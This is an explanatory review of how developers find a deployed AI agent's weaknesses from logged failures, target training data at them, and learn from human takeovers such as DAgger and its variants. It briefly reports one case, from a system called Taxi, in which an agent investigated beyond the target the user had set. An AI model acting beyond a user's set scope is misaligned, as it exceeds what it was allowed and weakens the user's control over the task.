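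The rest of the training data consists of corrected failures, "hard negatives" (similar inputs with a different correct answer) and, if the model has been fine-tuned before, a sample of its earlier training data. The system trains from the original base model each time, so undoing a bad round only requires going back to the previous dataset.

A new version must then pass a regression check. It has to reach a target score on the logged failures, normally 96%, and get at most two answers wrong on a sample of inputs the old version handled correctly. It must also get at most two wrong on the previous round's evaluation set, so that fixing this month's failures doesn't bring back last month's.

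In a case study by Atreja and colleagues, the deployed model sorted 2,999 requests from CLINC150, a public dataset, into 30 categories and got 453 (15.1%) wrong. The retraining system grouped these failures mainly by which labels the model had confused. For example, 39 of the 40 misclassified questions about flight status had gone to the general "time" category, apparently because both kinds of question often begin with "how long". The system then trained a new model on 1,254 examples, which corrected 450 of the 453 failures and kept 197 of 198 sampled successes. One of the three remaining failures was a weather question that the dataset had mislabelled as a question about replacing a bank card. The system added 17 examples for the other two, but the score fell to 98.5%, so it restored the earlier version. The run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

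The paper summarises this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, which is misleading. The 84.9% is accuracy on all 2,999 requests, while 99.3% is the share of the old failures that the new model corrected. The new model was also trained on corrected versions of those failures, so the result mostly shows that it learned the examples it was given. A fair test would use new requests from the same users.

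In a second case study, the model had to find names of people, places and organisations in text from CoNLL-2003, another public dataset. It reported 11,367 names that weren't there and missed only 1,890, so the system built training data with many passages that contained no names. The F1 score, which combines both kinds of error and reaches 1 when there are none, rose from 0.345 to 0.810. But the system also switched to a larger model and raised the confidence needed to report a name to 0.99, so the gain can't be attributed to the new data alone.

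Atreja and colleagues also used synthetic logs in which the share of harmful examples grew from 15% to 40%. In all seven scenarios, Pioneer Agent's deployed model improved or held steady, and it finished well ahead of a model retrained on all the incoming data. Pioneer Agent keeps the old version whenever a new one scores worse, so its deployed model could hardly have declined. The model retrained on everything had no such protection. A separate experiment is needed to test whether data aimed at a weakness improves a model more than the same amount of other data.

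The "fixable" label can save a lot of effort. When Pioneer Agent trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions, it attributed 89% of the failures to facts the model didn't know, and it stopped at 48.6% accuracy. The label is harder to assign for a web agent, because the wrong step could be any of dozens of clicks. Pioneer Agent doesn't face this problem because each of its models gives one answer to one input.

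### Which weak area should come first?

Suppose a developer has grouped a web agent's failures by type of website. People then read a sample from each group to estimate how many of the failures could be fixed by training. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of website | Tasks per week | Failures | Failure rate | Share training could fix | Fixable failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
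| Retail | 6,000 | 480 | 8% | 10% | 48 |
| Airlines | 1,500 | 450 | 30% | 60% | 270 |
| Government forms | 200 | 110 | 55% | 70% | 77 |
| Map sites | 40 | 30 | 75% | 50% | 15 |

Airlines come first, with 270 failures a week that training could fix. Retail has the most failures, but most of them might come from items out of stock or shops that block automated visitors. Map sites have the highest failure rate, but few people use the agent there.

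The failure rate for map sites is also uncertain because it comes from only 40 tasks. For a measured rate p̂ in n tasks, the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that reasonably fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.75, n = 40 and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the range is about 60% to 86%. For airlines, with 1,500 tasks, it is only about 28% to 32%. Both ranges are valid only if the tasks are independent and the developer has counted the failures correctly.

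The estimates of what training could fix are even less certain, since they depend on someone's judgement. In this example the order is fairly safe, because retail would overtake airlines only if training could fix more than 56% of retail failures. But a missed deadline on a government form may hurt a user more than a failed flight search. If the developer counted each failed form as four ordinary failures, government forms would come first, with 308. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise uses frequency to decide which classes of failure to measure first, then sets the final order by consequence and repair cost.

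Grouping results by website can also make one weakness look like several. If the agent struggles with the same kind of calendar on a pharmacy site, airline sites and government forms, the developer should collect demonstrations of that calendar from all three.

### A formula for choosing what to collect

The formula that Jiang and colleagues give for active collection is more general than this table. It chooses the next task *m* for an agent with policy π by maximising

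$$C(m,\pi) \;+\; \alpha_D \sum_i \Delta_D(m, m_i) \;-\; \sum_k \alpha_k\, \Delta_G(m, m_k).$$

The first term, C, is the task's learning potential, or how much the current agent could gain from training on it. The second is a diversity bonus that grows with the distance Δ between the new task and the best tasks found so far, *mᵢ*. The third, which the paper calls grounding, is a penalty for distance from a set of seed tasks that people care about, *mₖ*. The weights α set the balance, and a developer could give airline bookings a larger weight than map searches because more users ask for bookings.

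A task's learning potential depends on three conditions. The agent must have room to improve, since it can't learn anything from a task it already does perfectly. It must be able to learn efficiently, because training would stall on many tasks far beyond its abilities. And the task's solution must be consistent with the solutions to other tasks. If the demonstrations for one shop always accept the suggested delivery date and those for a nearly identical shop always reject it, with no visible reason for the difference, the agent can't learn to match both.

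If the developer drops the diversity bonus, the search may keep returning to a few tasks with high learning potential, such as variants of one airline's calendar. Without the grounding penalty, it will also find hard, varied tasks that nobody wants done. If learning potential is left out, the search will find varied, useful tasks, but the agent may already handle them well or be unable to learn them. A purely random failure can also look like learning potential. If a site times out on one visit in five, the agent will keep failing there however much it trains. Jiang and colleagues suggest averaging over many attempts or modelling the randomness directly.

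The formula clarifies what the developer has to trade off, but it doesn't specify how to measure learning potential or the distance between two web tasks. The share of failures that training could fix, shown in the table above, is a rough substitute for the first two conditions.

### Is it too late to wait for failures?

When developers find weaknesses through failures in use, users experience those failures first. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, which is mainly about cars and robots, Chang, Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argue against relying mainly on this method. In 2023 a Tesla hit a parked firetruck in a fatal crash, and in 2025 another Tesla knocked down child-sized dummies near a parked school bus. The researchers argue that both cars had the same weakness, failing to stop for a public service vehicle with pedestrians nearby, and that fixing this general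 weakness after the first crash would have prevented the second incident. The example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence, because the researchers only infer that the company patched the firetruck case, and the news reports they cite name two different driving systems, Autopilot and FSD.

Their mathematical argument starts from the coupon collector's problem: how long it takes to collect a full set of coupons when each draw is random. The early ones come quickly, but with 1,000 equally likely coupons, the last one alone takes 1,000 draws on average. Rare failures behave in the same way. Suppose there are M failure scenarios in K equal groups, and each round of use brings up one scenario at random. A "reactive" developer repairs only the scenario that appeared, with probability p_R of success. A "proactive" developer tries to repair its whole group, with a lower probability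 p_P. The expected numbers of rounds until everything is fixed are

$$E[T_R] = \frac{M}{p_R}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\frac{1}{s}, \qquad E[T_P] = \frac{K}{p_P}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{1}{s}.$$

With 1,000 scenarios in 100 groups, and success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the reactive developer needs about 15,000 rounds and the proactive one about 2,100. The proactive developer's backlog of known but unrepaired failures may be slightly larger at first, but later becomes smaller. These results assume that all scenarios are equally common, that one successful repair fixes a whole group, and that the model never loses an earlier repair.

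The calculation is a good argument for grouping failures but a weaker one for testing in advance, because even the proactive developer in the model waits until a failure from each group appears in use. The case for earlier testing rests on the researchers' proposed "test space", a map of the conditions a system must handle. The developer draws it up from written requirements before looking at any data. For a web agent, it might include calendars, pop-ups, multi-page forms and expired logins. The developer could test each condition before release and later place real failures on the same map. Chang and colleagues leave open how to find all the conditions, represent them and match failures to them.

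They also accept that reacting may be enough when few errors are possible, when failures don't share causes, or when fixing a whole group of failures is far harder than fixing one. Urgent incidents need an immediate patch either way. NVIDIA itself has used logged failures to improve an assistant for its employees.

Testing in advance, like a simulator, covers only the conditions the developer thinks to include. Official handbooks list many of the conditions that driving tests need to cover, but the web has no such handbook.

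*Taxi* (2026) describes problems that developers found only when they grouped the steps of many real runs. In one case, a revoked access token, the key that lets software sign in to a service, was causing failures across unrelated runs. In another, the agent repeatedly tried to use a tool that wasn't installed. In a third, it investigated beyond the target the user had set. The agents often worked around the problem and finished the task, so a list of failed tasks would have missed these cases. The first two needed no new training data, since the developer could replace the token and install the tool.

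## Does data aimed at weaknesses teach more than other data?

Once the developer has confirmed that the assistant can't operate delivery calendars and that training could fix this, they need examples. These can come from recordings of people at work, tutorial videos, practice tasks built around the failure, or a stronger model that can already use a calendar. Finding a weakness costs money, so targeting it is worthwhile only if 500 calendar examples improve the agent more than 500 examples chosen without regard to its weaknesses. The few direct comparisons favour targeted examples, but most were small and none used a deployed agent.

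### Recording people at work

The simplest method is to pay someone who knows the pharmacy's website to record themselves placing an order. An employer can also record its staff doing their normal work. This produces far more data for the money, but much of it will show things the agent can already do.

Meta tried this in April 2026 with its Model Capability Initiative, a tool that logged employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks. Its models had trouble with things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta explained that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). It also said it used the data for no other purpose.

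Many employees objected, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition. After weeks of protest, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request.

The objectors' case grew stronger on 22 June, when Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that the tool had let the whole company see sensitive data. Meta paused the programme and began a security investigation. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that nobody knew how long the pause would last. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended.

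The episode shows more about the drawbacks of such recordings than about how much they teach, but it suggests that targeting a weakness can help protect privacy. If the problem is dropdown menus, a developer could ask 50 volunteers to complete 20 menu tasks each on test accounts, which would give 1,000 relevant examples without recording anyone's private messages.

### Searching videos for what the agent lacks

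Tutorial videos show people using almost every kind of software, but they don't come with a record of each click. *CUA-Master* describes a system that reconstructs the clicks and uses the agent's weaknesses to decide which videos to look for.

After each round of training, the developers break down the agent's failures and success rates by field and application. The weak areas guide the next search for videos, which draws on a list of more than 650 applications in eight fields. The system combines an application's name with words such as "tutorial", searches YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili, and discards videos that don't show usable computer work.

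A second model, the annotator, cuts each remaining video into separate tasks. To find the actions, the system looks for moments when the narrator says a word such as "click" or "drag" and the screen changes at about the same time. The annotator then compares the frames before and after each moment and records what the person did and where on the screen.

These reconstructions can contain mistakes, so the system also uses them to build new tasks. It breaks each one into reusable steps, notes what each step requires and how to check it, and combines steps into longer tasks that an agent attempts on virtual machines. If an attempt fails, the annotator estimates where it first went wrong. The system restores the machine to a saved state before that point, and the agent tries again with a description of the problem. On tasks that combined 40 steps across three applications, this produced a successful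 run 49.8% of the time, compared with 14.6% for restarting from the beginning with the same number of retries.

The three rounds of supervised training added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. Later rounds had a larger share of software development, research and productivity tasks than the first, and a smaller share of business administration tasks. The developers then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks. The table compares the finished agent with the model it started from and with Qwen-3.8-27B, a newer general model of the same size.

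| Benchmark | Starting model (Qwen-3.5-27B) | CUA-Master-27B | Gain | Qwen-3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 | 25.6 | 81.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 14.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 19.1 |

The two OSWorld benchmarks test work in ordinary desktop programs, while the other two also let the agent type commands. Successive rounds raised the scores on all four. Reinforcement learning added about 15 points each on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. The three supervised rounds added the rest, roughly 21 points on OSWorld 2.0 and 9 on Agents' Last Exam.

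These gains are large, but we can't tell from them whether targeting helped. Each round started from the same base model with a bigger dataset, so later versions had both more data and better-targeted data. The developers did not train a comparison model on 115,000 tasks chosen without regard to weaknesses. Qwen-3.8-27B did about as well on both OSWorld benchmarks, so this system is not the only way to reach such scores.

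### Building practice tasks from failures

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes how AI agents turn failures into new tasks. One agent reads each failed run and decides whether the model, the environment, the task or the automatic checker was at fault. If it was the model, the agent assigns a cause, such as missing knowledge of an application or losing track of what it had already done. Other agents then write tasks for the next round that target the most common and most serious causes.

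The developers also collected data on six kinds of wrong action that recur across applications, such as clicking the wrong one of two similar icons or declaring a task finished before pressing "save". The system searches old runs for the action that started each failure. When it finds too few examples, agents build tasks around the relevant part of the interface and record new attempts. Rare but serious errors therefore make up more of the training data than they would in ordinary logs.

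Tasks built from failures have to preserve whatever made the original task hard. The developers reviewed failed runs on real phones by another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, and found that 9.1% of the failures involved controls such as scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers. The model kept swiping by a fixed amount and overshooting the target value. Simulated apps typically let an agent set such values by typing or tapping once. If the developer of our shopping assistant generated 500 date-picking tasks in a simulator like that, the assistant could master them all and still fail on the pharmacy's calendar.

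A weakness can also be too severe for practice to help. In its final training stage, the Qwen system makes several attempts at each task and scores each attempt against the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{Std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where *rᵢ* is 1 if attempt *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, *r̄* is the average over the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones score about +1.7 and the failed ones about −0.6, so training makes the successful actions more likely. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

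The developers therefore have the agent practice mostly on tasks that it completes some of the time. They occasionally have it retry tasks it has never completed, and move these into full training once an attempt succeeds. An assistant that has never got past the pharmacy's calendar is probably better off starting with a few demonstrations and practicing afterwards.

The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen-UI-Agent completed 73.6% of tasks on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, compared with 41.5% for the model it was built from. Its developers had also added practice on real phones, typed commands and large-scale reinforcement learning, and they don't report results for a version trained on untargeted tasks. As with CUA-Master, the score shows that the whole system works, but not how much the targeting contributed.

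### Can the agent supply its own examples?

In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tested whether training an agent on its own successful runs could reduce the need for human demonstrations. They used seven robot tasks, five of them simulated. They trained a policy on a small number of human demonstrations, let it attempt the task repeatedly, added its successful runs to the training data and trained it again. This typically raised success by around 10%, but adding more human demonstrations often raised it more.

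A robot trained on 20 demonstrations hung a roll of tape on a hook 44% of the time. Adding 40 of its own successful runs raised this to 55%, but adding 320 left it below 50%. A robot trained on 50 demonstrations, with none of its own runs, succeeded 80% of the time. More human demonstrations beat one round of the robot's own runs in five of the seven tasks. The exceptions were placing a mug on a plate and fitting a nut onto a peg. In the nut task, the robot succeeded 53% of the time with 100 demonstrations, and up to 64% with 50 demonstrations and its own runs.

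Repeating the process also gave mixed results. Three rounds raised the success rate on one simulated task from 16.5% to 78%, but four rounds lowered it on another from 44.5% to 35%.

The robot's own runs also took human work. Someone has to build a way to put the objects back after each attempt and a reliable check for success. Even after the researchers had labelled about 700 runs by hand, the model they trained to judge whether a robot had folded a sock properly was wrong about 15% of the time. A web agent needs similar work, since somebody has to cancel its practice orders and check that it chose the right date.

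The researchers kept only successful runs in most of these experiments, so the robots mostly trained on more of what they could already do. *CUA-Master* reports a similar result for computer agents, whose scores improved only a little when each round's model served as the annotator for the next. Stronger annotators consistently produced larger gains. An annotator that doesn't understand a program will presumably write poor tasks and wrong corrections for it.

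Still, the robot results are too pessimistic a guide to today's agents. CUA-Master's reinforcement learning also used the agent's own attempts, and it added about 15 points on each of two hard benchmarks. The agent learned from both failures and successes, and each task had a purpose-built checker. Mirchandani and colleagues also tried learning from both, but they used an older method and far less data, and found no advantage over using successes alone.

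### Using a stronger model as the teacher

A stronger model can supply correct actions in situations the agent can't handle. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learn from Weaknesses*, built a complete system around this idea for small models that operate desktop programs. They give the small model (the student) and a larger one (the teacher) the same tasks, starting with a few that a person can set up within an hour. The system keeps the tasks

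$$\mathcal{F} = \{\,q : v_T(q) = 1,\; v_S(q) = 0\,\},$$

where *v* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *T* is the teacher and *S* the student. Since the teacher succeeded, a broken task or a missing file is unlikely to explain the student's failure. This gives the developer a quick way to separate real weaknesses from faults in the test, although it also throws away any task that defeats both models.

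Next, a model summarises the student's mistakes in a "weakness report", and a task generator uses the report to write more tasks of the same kind. In each round the generator also writes some tasks without the report, to explore parts of the program that earlier tasks missed.

The system replays the teacher's successful run and has the student propose an action at each step. It keeps only the steps where the student's action differs from the teacher's, and training makes the teacher's action more likely relative to the student's. If the student chose the wrong kind of action, such as typing where it should have clicked, training corrects both its description of what to do and the action itself. If it chose the right kind of action but clicked in the wrong place, training corrects only the action.

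This raised the average success rate across eight programs from 50.7% to 62.2% for one student, EvoCUA-8B, and from 37.7% to 48.7% for another, OpenCUA-7B. EvoCUA-8B outperformed its teacher, a model four times its size, on three of the programs.

A stronger teacher helped the student only up to a point. On spreadsheet tasks, teachers that succeeded 51% and 64% of the time both brought the student to a 41% success rate, while a teacher that succeeded 36% of the time brought it to only 30.5%. A developer choosing between two capable teachers may therefore do better to spend money on more precise targeting than on the stronger teacher.

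### What happens when only the targeting changes?

To isolate the effect of targeting, Kim and colleagues removed the weakness report and generated data in two other ways. One produced the same number of trajectories in a single batch. The other used several rounds, as the full system does. The table gives EvoCUA-8B's success rates in a spreadsheet program, a presentation program, a media player and a code editor.

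| Training data | Spreadsheet | Presentation | Media player | Code editor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 37.7% | 45.7% | 51.3% | 40.7% |
| One batch, no report | 34.6% | 39.7% | 47.1% | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Several rounds, no report | 24.8% | 42.6% | 43.1% | 72.5% | 45.7% |
| Several rounds, with report | 41.1% | 50.4% | 56.9% | 72.5% | 55.2% |

Targeted data beat the single untargeted batch by 6.4 points on average and the untargeted rounds by 9.5. This is the most direct evidence that targeting helps a computer agent. But the benefit varied between programs, and there was none for the code editor. Some of the tests were small. The media player scores are consistent with 17 tasks tried three times each, so the gap between 43.1% and 56.9% may be only seven runs.

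Models also improved more when the data addressed their own weaknesses rather than another model's. When Kim and colleagues trained OpenCUA-7B on data built from EvoCUA-8B's failures, it averaged 33.3% over the four programs, barely above the 31.9% it scored without training. Data built from its own failures raised the average to 41.4%. The difference was smaller for EvoCUA-8B, which scored 50.8% with data aimed at OpenCUA-7B's weaknesses and 55.2% with data aimed at its own. A developer who switches to a different base model should therefore look for weaknesses again before buying more data.

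The same may apply after a few rounds of training. The system collects failures only from the student before any training, so later rounds can keep adding tasks for problems that earlier data would already have fixed. In the two programs where the researchers varied the number of rounds, scores rose at first and then fell with further rounds.

Kim and colleagues also compared their system, which averaged 55.2%, with other ways of gathering data under the same training budget. A sample of human-checked recordings gave an average of 46.5%, and three systems that generate tasks without considering the student's weaknesses gave between 45.1% and 46.9%. The comparison may not be fair, because the student scored only 45.5% when the researchers used ordinary supervised learning on their own targeted data. If they trained the student on the other data in the same ordinary way, most of the apparent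 advantage comes from their system's training method. Even in the fairer comparison in the table, the benefit of targeting might depend on a training method that corrects specific mistakes.

*EvalTree* (2025) provides a second controlled comparison, for models that answer maths and programming questions. A language model labels the skill each question requires, and the method then groups the questions into a tree, with broad skills such as algebra near the top and narrower ones below. The method reports a branch as a weakness only if statistical tests show that the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that branch and on all its sufficiently large sub-branches. If a model does badly in algebra only because of abstract algebra, the method therefore reports abstract algebra as the weakness.

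The researchers then had a language model write four equal-sized sets of new training questions. One set targeted the weaknesses found with the tree, two targeted weaknesses found by older methods, and one used only a general description of the benchmark. The researchers repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The set based on the tree gave the highest accuracy on both the maths and the programming tests. It clearly beat the general set, and also the sets based on older methods, so the quality of the diagnosis matters too.

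This is good evidence that targeting can help, partly because the researchers measured accuracy on the whole benchmark, not just the weak topics. But the weaknesses and the test questions came from the same benchmark, whereas a web agent's future tasks may differ from its past ones. The models also gave a single answer to each question, while an agent must take a long series of actions.

Apparent weaknesses can also be misleading. When the researchers applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on sensitive topics. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters had preferred models that complied over those that refused. A developer who collected data to fix this apparent weakness would have trained the model to give toxic answers.

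The third comparison used human demonstrations. For two robot tasks, Mirchandani and colleagues recorded where the objects were at the start of each failed run, then asked people for complete demonstrations from those positions. These helped more than the same number of demonstrations from random positions. On one task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the advantage shrank as the researchers added data, as one would expect if the first few demonstrations cover the most common failures.

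Collecting more of the robot's own successful runs from the same difficult positions gave no such advantage. Targeting worked when a person showed the robot what to do. (The researchers asked for whole demonstrations because it is hard for a person to supply one correct action in the middle of someone else's failed attempt, a difficulty that takeovers avoid.)

### The case for breadth

Developers can target only the weaknesses they have seen. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, argue that web agents have mainly lacked varied training data. Existing collections of human demonstrations covered at most about 200 popular websites, while the web has more than 300 million. When the researchers trained agents on all the human data from two of these collections, WebLINX and Mind2Web, the agents did poorly on a diverse set of real sites.

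They then built a system called InSTA to gather data from far more sites. One language model screened a million website addresses, rejected 85% as unsafe or unsuitable, and proposed a task for each of the remaining 150,000. A second model attempted the tasks and a third judged the results. Adding this data to the human demonstrations improved performance on diverse sites by 149% for WebLINX and 156% for Mind2Web. These gains are relative, so a 149% improvement means the new score is about two and a half times the original, and it could still be low.

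The result is a strong argument against relying on demonstrations from a few familiar sites. It doesn't show that broad data is better than targeted data, because the researchers added a new dataset to an old one and didn't test a version aimed at the agents' weaknesses. Some of the improvement may also come from having more data.

People are also worse at writing tasks for unfamiliar sites. For less popular websites, only 40% of the tasks that human annotators wrote were feasible, compared with more than 80% of those written by language models. So a developer whose agent is weak on obscure sites may need to find people who use those sites, or let a model propose the tasks.

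Mirchandani and colleagues found a benefit from variety too, even in data a robot produced itself. Their robot, trained on 50 demonstrations with one roll of tape, practised with a roll of a different colour. Adding 50 of its successes to its training data raised its performance with the new roll from 27% to 51%, and with the original roll from 80% to 83%. An agent's own runs may therefore be more useful when they come from conditions it is only beginning to handle.

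Whether targeted or broad data is the better buy depends on how common the weakness is. If a share *p* of requests fall in the weak area, the change in the overall success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{weak}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose 5% of requests involve a calendar, and 500 calendar demonstrations raise success on those requests by 40 points without affecting anything else. The overall success rate rises by 2 points. If 500 randomly chosen demonstrations would raise success by 1 point everywhere, the targeted set helps twice as much. But if only 2% of requests involve a calendar, the targeted set adds just 0.8 points and the random one is better. Even at 5%, if the targeted set also makes the agent 1 point worse at everything else, its overall gain falls to 1.05 points, barely more than the random set's.

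These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer should compare targeted and random data. After training on equally expensive sets of each, the developer should measure success on new calendar tasks and on all other tasks. The results from Kim and colleagues cover only the first measurement. They trained a separate add-on for each program and tested it only on that program, so their results wouldn't show any damage elsewhere.

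A developer can combine targeted tasks with more varied ones. Jiang and colleagues' formula for choosing tasks includes a bonus for diversity, and the best-performing system in Kim and colleagues' experiments mixed targeted and exploratory tasks in every round. The researchers didn't test targeted tasks alone, so the right balance is still unknown.

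## What does an agent learn when a human takes over?

An expert's demonstration doesn't show how to recover from a mistake, because the expert doesn't make one. Kim and colleagues' system has the same gap, because every page in its training data comes from the teacher's successful run. A takeover starts on a page the agent reached through its own choices, so it can teach the agent to recover. The developer first has to work out why the person took over and which of the agent's actions caused the trouble.

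### How one error leads to another

Suppose the assistant has learned from recordings of experts completing 500 pharmacy orders without a mistake. On its next order, it opens the wrong month in the delivery calendar, and none of the recordings shows how to get back to the right one. The assistant picks a date anyway, and the site responds with an error message that isn't in the recordings either. Each mistake takes the assistant further from the situations it has seen experts handle.

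*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video games in which a program got into situations that the expert's demonstrations didn't cover. In the first, a program learned to steer a kart by imitating a human player. Extra laps from the human didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. In the second, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program trained to imitate it sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and often got stuck there, because it had no example to follow.

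The damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the probability that the agent departs from the expert's choice, measured on the states that the expert visits. If each of the task's T steps costs between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where J is the expected total cost, π is the agent's policy and π\* is the expert's. The agent has up to T chances to make its first error, each with probability of about ε, and that error can spoil up to T steps.

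The limit is much lower if the agent has an error rate of ε on the states that it reaches itself:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. For a 20-step task with ε = 0.02 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 8 under the first formula and 0.8 under the second. For a 40-step task, the limits are 32 and 1.6.

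Both formulas give worst cases, but the first uses the agent's error rate on pages the expert reached, and the second uses its error rate on pages it reached by itself. An agent that errs on 2% of the expert's pages may err on 10% of its own, and the second formula would then allow an extra cost of 4. The value of u also depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. The agent can correct a wrong month in a click or two, but ordering the wrong medicine may ruin the whole task. If u is 20 and the error rate is 2%, the second formula gives 8, the same as the first.

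### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to reduce the agent's errors on the states that it reaches itself. It works as follows:

1. An expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The developer runs this policy and records the states it reaches. The expert can choose some of the actions in early rounds, so that a weak policy doesn't spend the whole run stuck in one place.
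3. The expert labels each recorded state with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps whichever version does best on a validation test.

In the pharmacy example, the expert would label the page showing the wrong month with the correct action, clicking the arrow back to the right month. In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

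DAgger is mathematically guaranteed to produce at least one version, though not necessarily the last, that comes within a small constant of the second formula, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u times T. The guarantee assumes that the expert can label any state the agent reaches, and that some policy of the kind being trained can imitate the expert well on all of those states. It also assumes a training loss with a single valley, so that training can't settle in the wrong one. Large neural networks don't have such a loss, so a developer can use DAgger's reasoning but can't count on its guarantee.

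### Who decides when to take over?

DAgger's third step is awkward for people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver whose steering doesn't move the car gets no feedback and so steers badly. If control switches randomly between the driver and the agent, the car seems slow to respond and the driver may overcorrect. Labelling web pages is easier because the page doesn't change while the expert decides, but the expert still has to work out what the agent was trying to do on each page.

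In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the agent, takes control when it gets into trouble, and decides when to hand control back. Only the person's actions while in control become training labels. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the car learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain imitation.

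The researchers also tested the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles. The car trained by plain imitation collided once and left the road six times. The one trained with DAgger collided once and left the road once, and the one trained with HG-DAgger did neither. The researchers caution that this test was too small to provide strong statistical evidence.

Human takeovers can also show an agent when to ask for help. Kelly and colleagues trained several copies of a driving policy and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. They recorded this measure whenever the human took over, and averaged the last quarter of the recorded values to set a threshold. The car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started above it.

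Somebody has to watch the agent all the time in HG-DAgger, which is impractical for an assistant with thousands of users. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore let the system request a takeover whenever

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a) > \beta.$$

Novelty measures how much several copies of the policy disagree about what to do in state *s*. Q̂ estimates the chance that the agent will finish the task after taking action *a*, with later success counting for slightly less, so 1 − Q̂ estimates the risk of failure. The system needs both tests because a familiar state can still be difficult. The assistant may have seen a pharmacy's payment page hundreds of times and still get it wrong, while a redesigned homepage would be novel but probably harmless.

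The developer can set a budget for help requests, such as 1% of steps, instead of choosing δ and β directly. The system then sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of past states exceeded. In one experiment, this produced requests on nearly 2% of steps, because novelty and risk each triggered them on about 1%. At that rate, an assistant handling 10,000 tasks a day, with 20 steps each, would ask for help about 4,000 times a day.

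The simulated robot in that experiment had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. It succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, 57 after HG-DAgger and 24 after plain imitation. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, the ThriftyDAgger score fell to 49. But successful training runs averaged about 44 human actions with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so the extra human data may explain part of the advantage.

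Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session when they requested help through ThriftyDAgger, and 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to take over. With ThriftyDAgger, the participants also had time to play a memory game between requests.

### When is the best moment?

Taking over too early uses the expert's time on steps the agent can already do, and taking over too late may miss the step the agent needed to learn. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, tested this by having an expert take over a simulated robot at fixed points in a drawer task and finish the task. They retrained the robot on the same number of expert actions for each takeover point. It succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately, and 78% when the expert had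 waited until step 80.

The system adjusts when it asks for help based on the expert's first actions. If the expert immediately reverses the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, so the system lowers its threshold for requesting help. If the robot would have made the same movements as the expert, the takeover probably came too early, so the system raises the threshold. A web agent's developer could use similar signs. A user who first presses "back" or empties the basket has probably taken over after the mistake, while a user whose clicks match the agent's next planned clicks may not have needed to take over.

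This method produced the most successful robot in 13 of 15 simulated comparisons. Human-gated takeovers did worse than the same amount of ordinary demonstrations in 12 of the 15, but a program stood in for the human in those tests. A fixed rule triggered each takeover only after a failure, and the program then completed the task. When a real robot plugged in a cable, human-gated takeovers did better than ordinary demonstrations, though not as well as the new method. The simulated results are therefore better evidence against late takeovers than against letting people decide when to take over.

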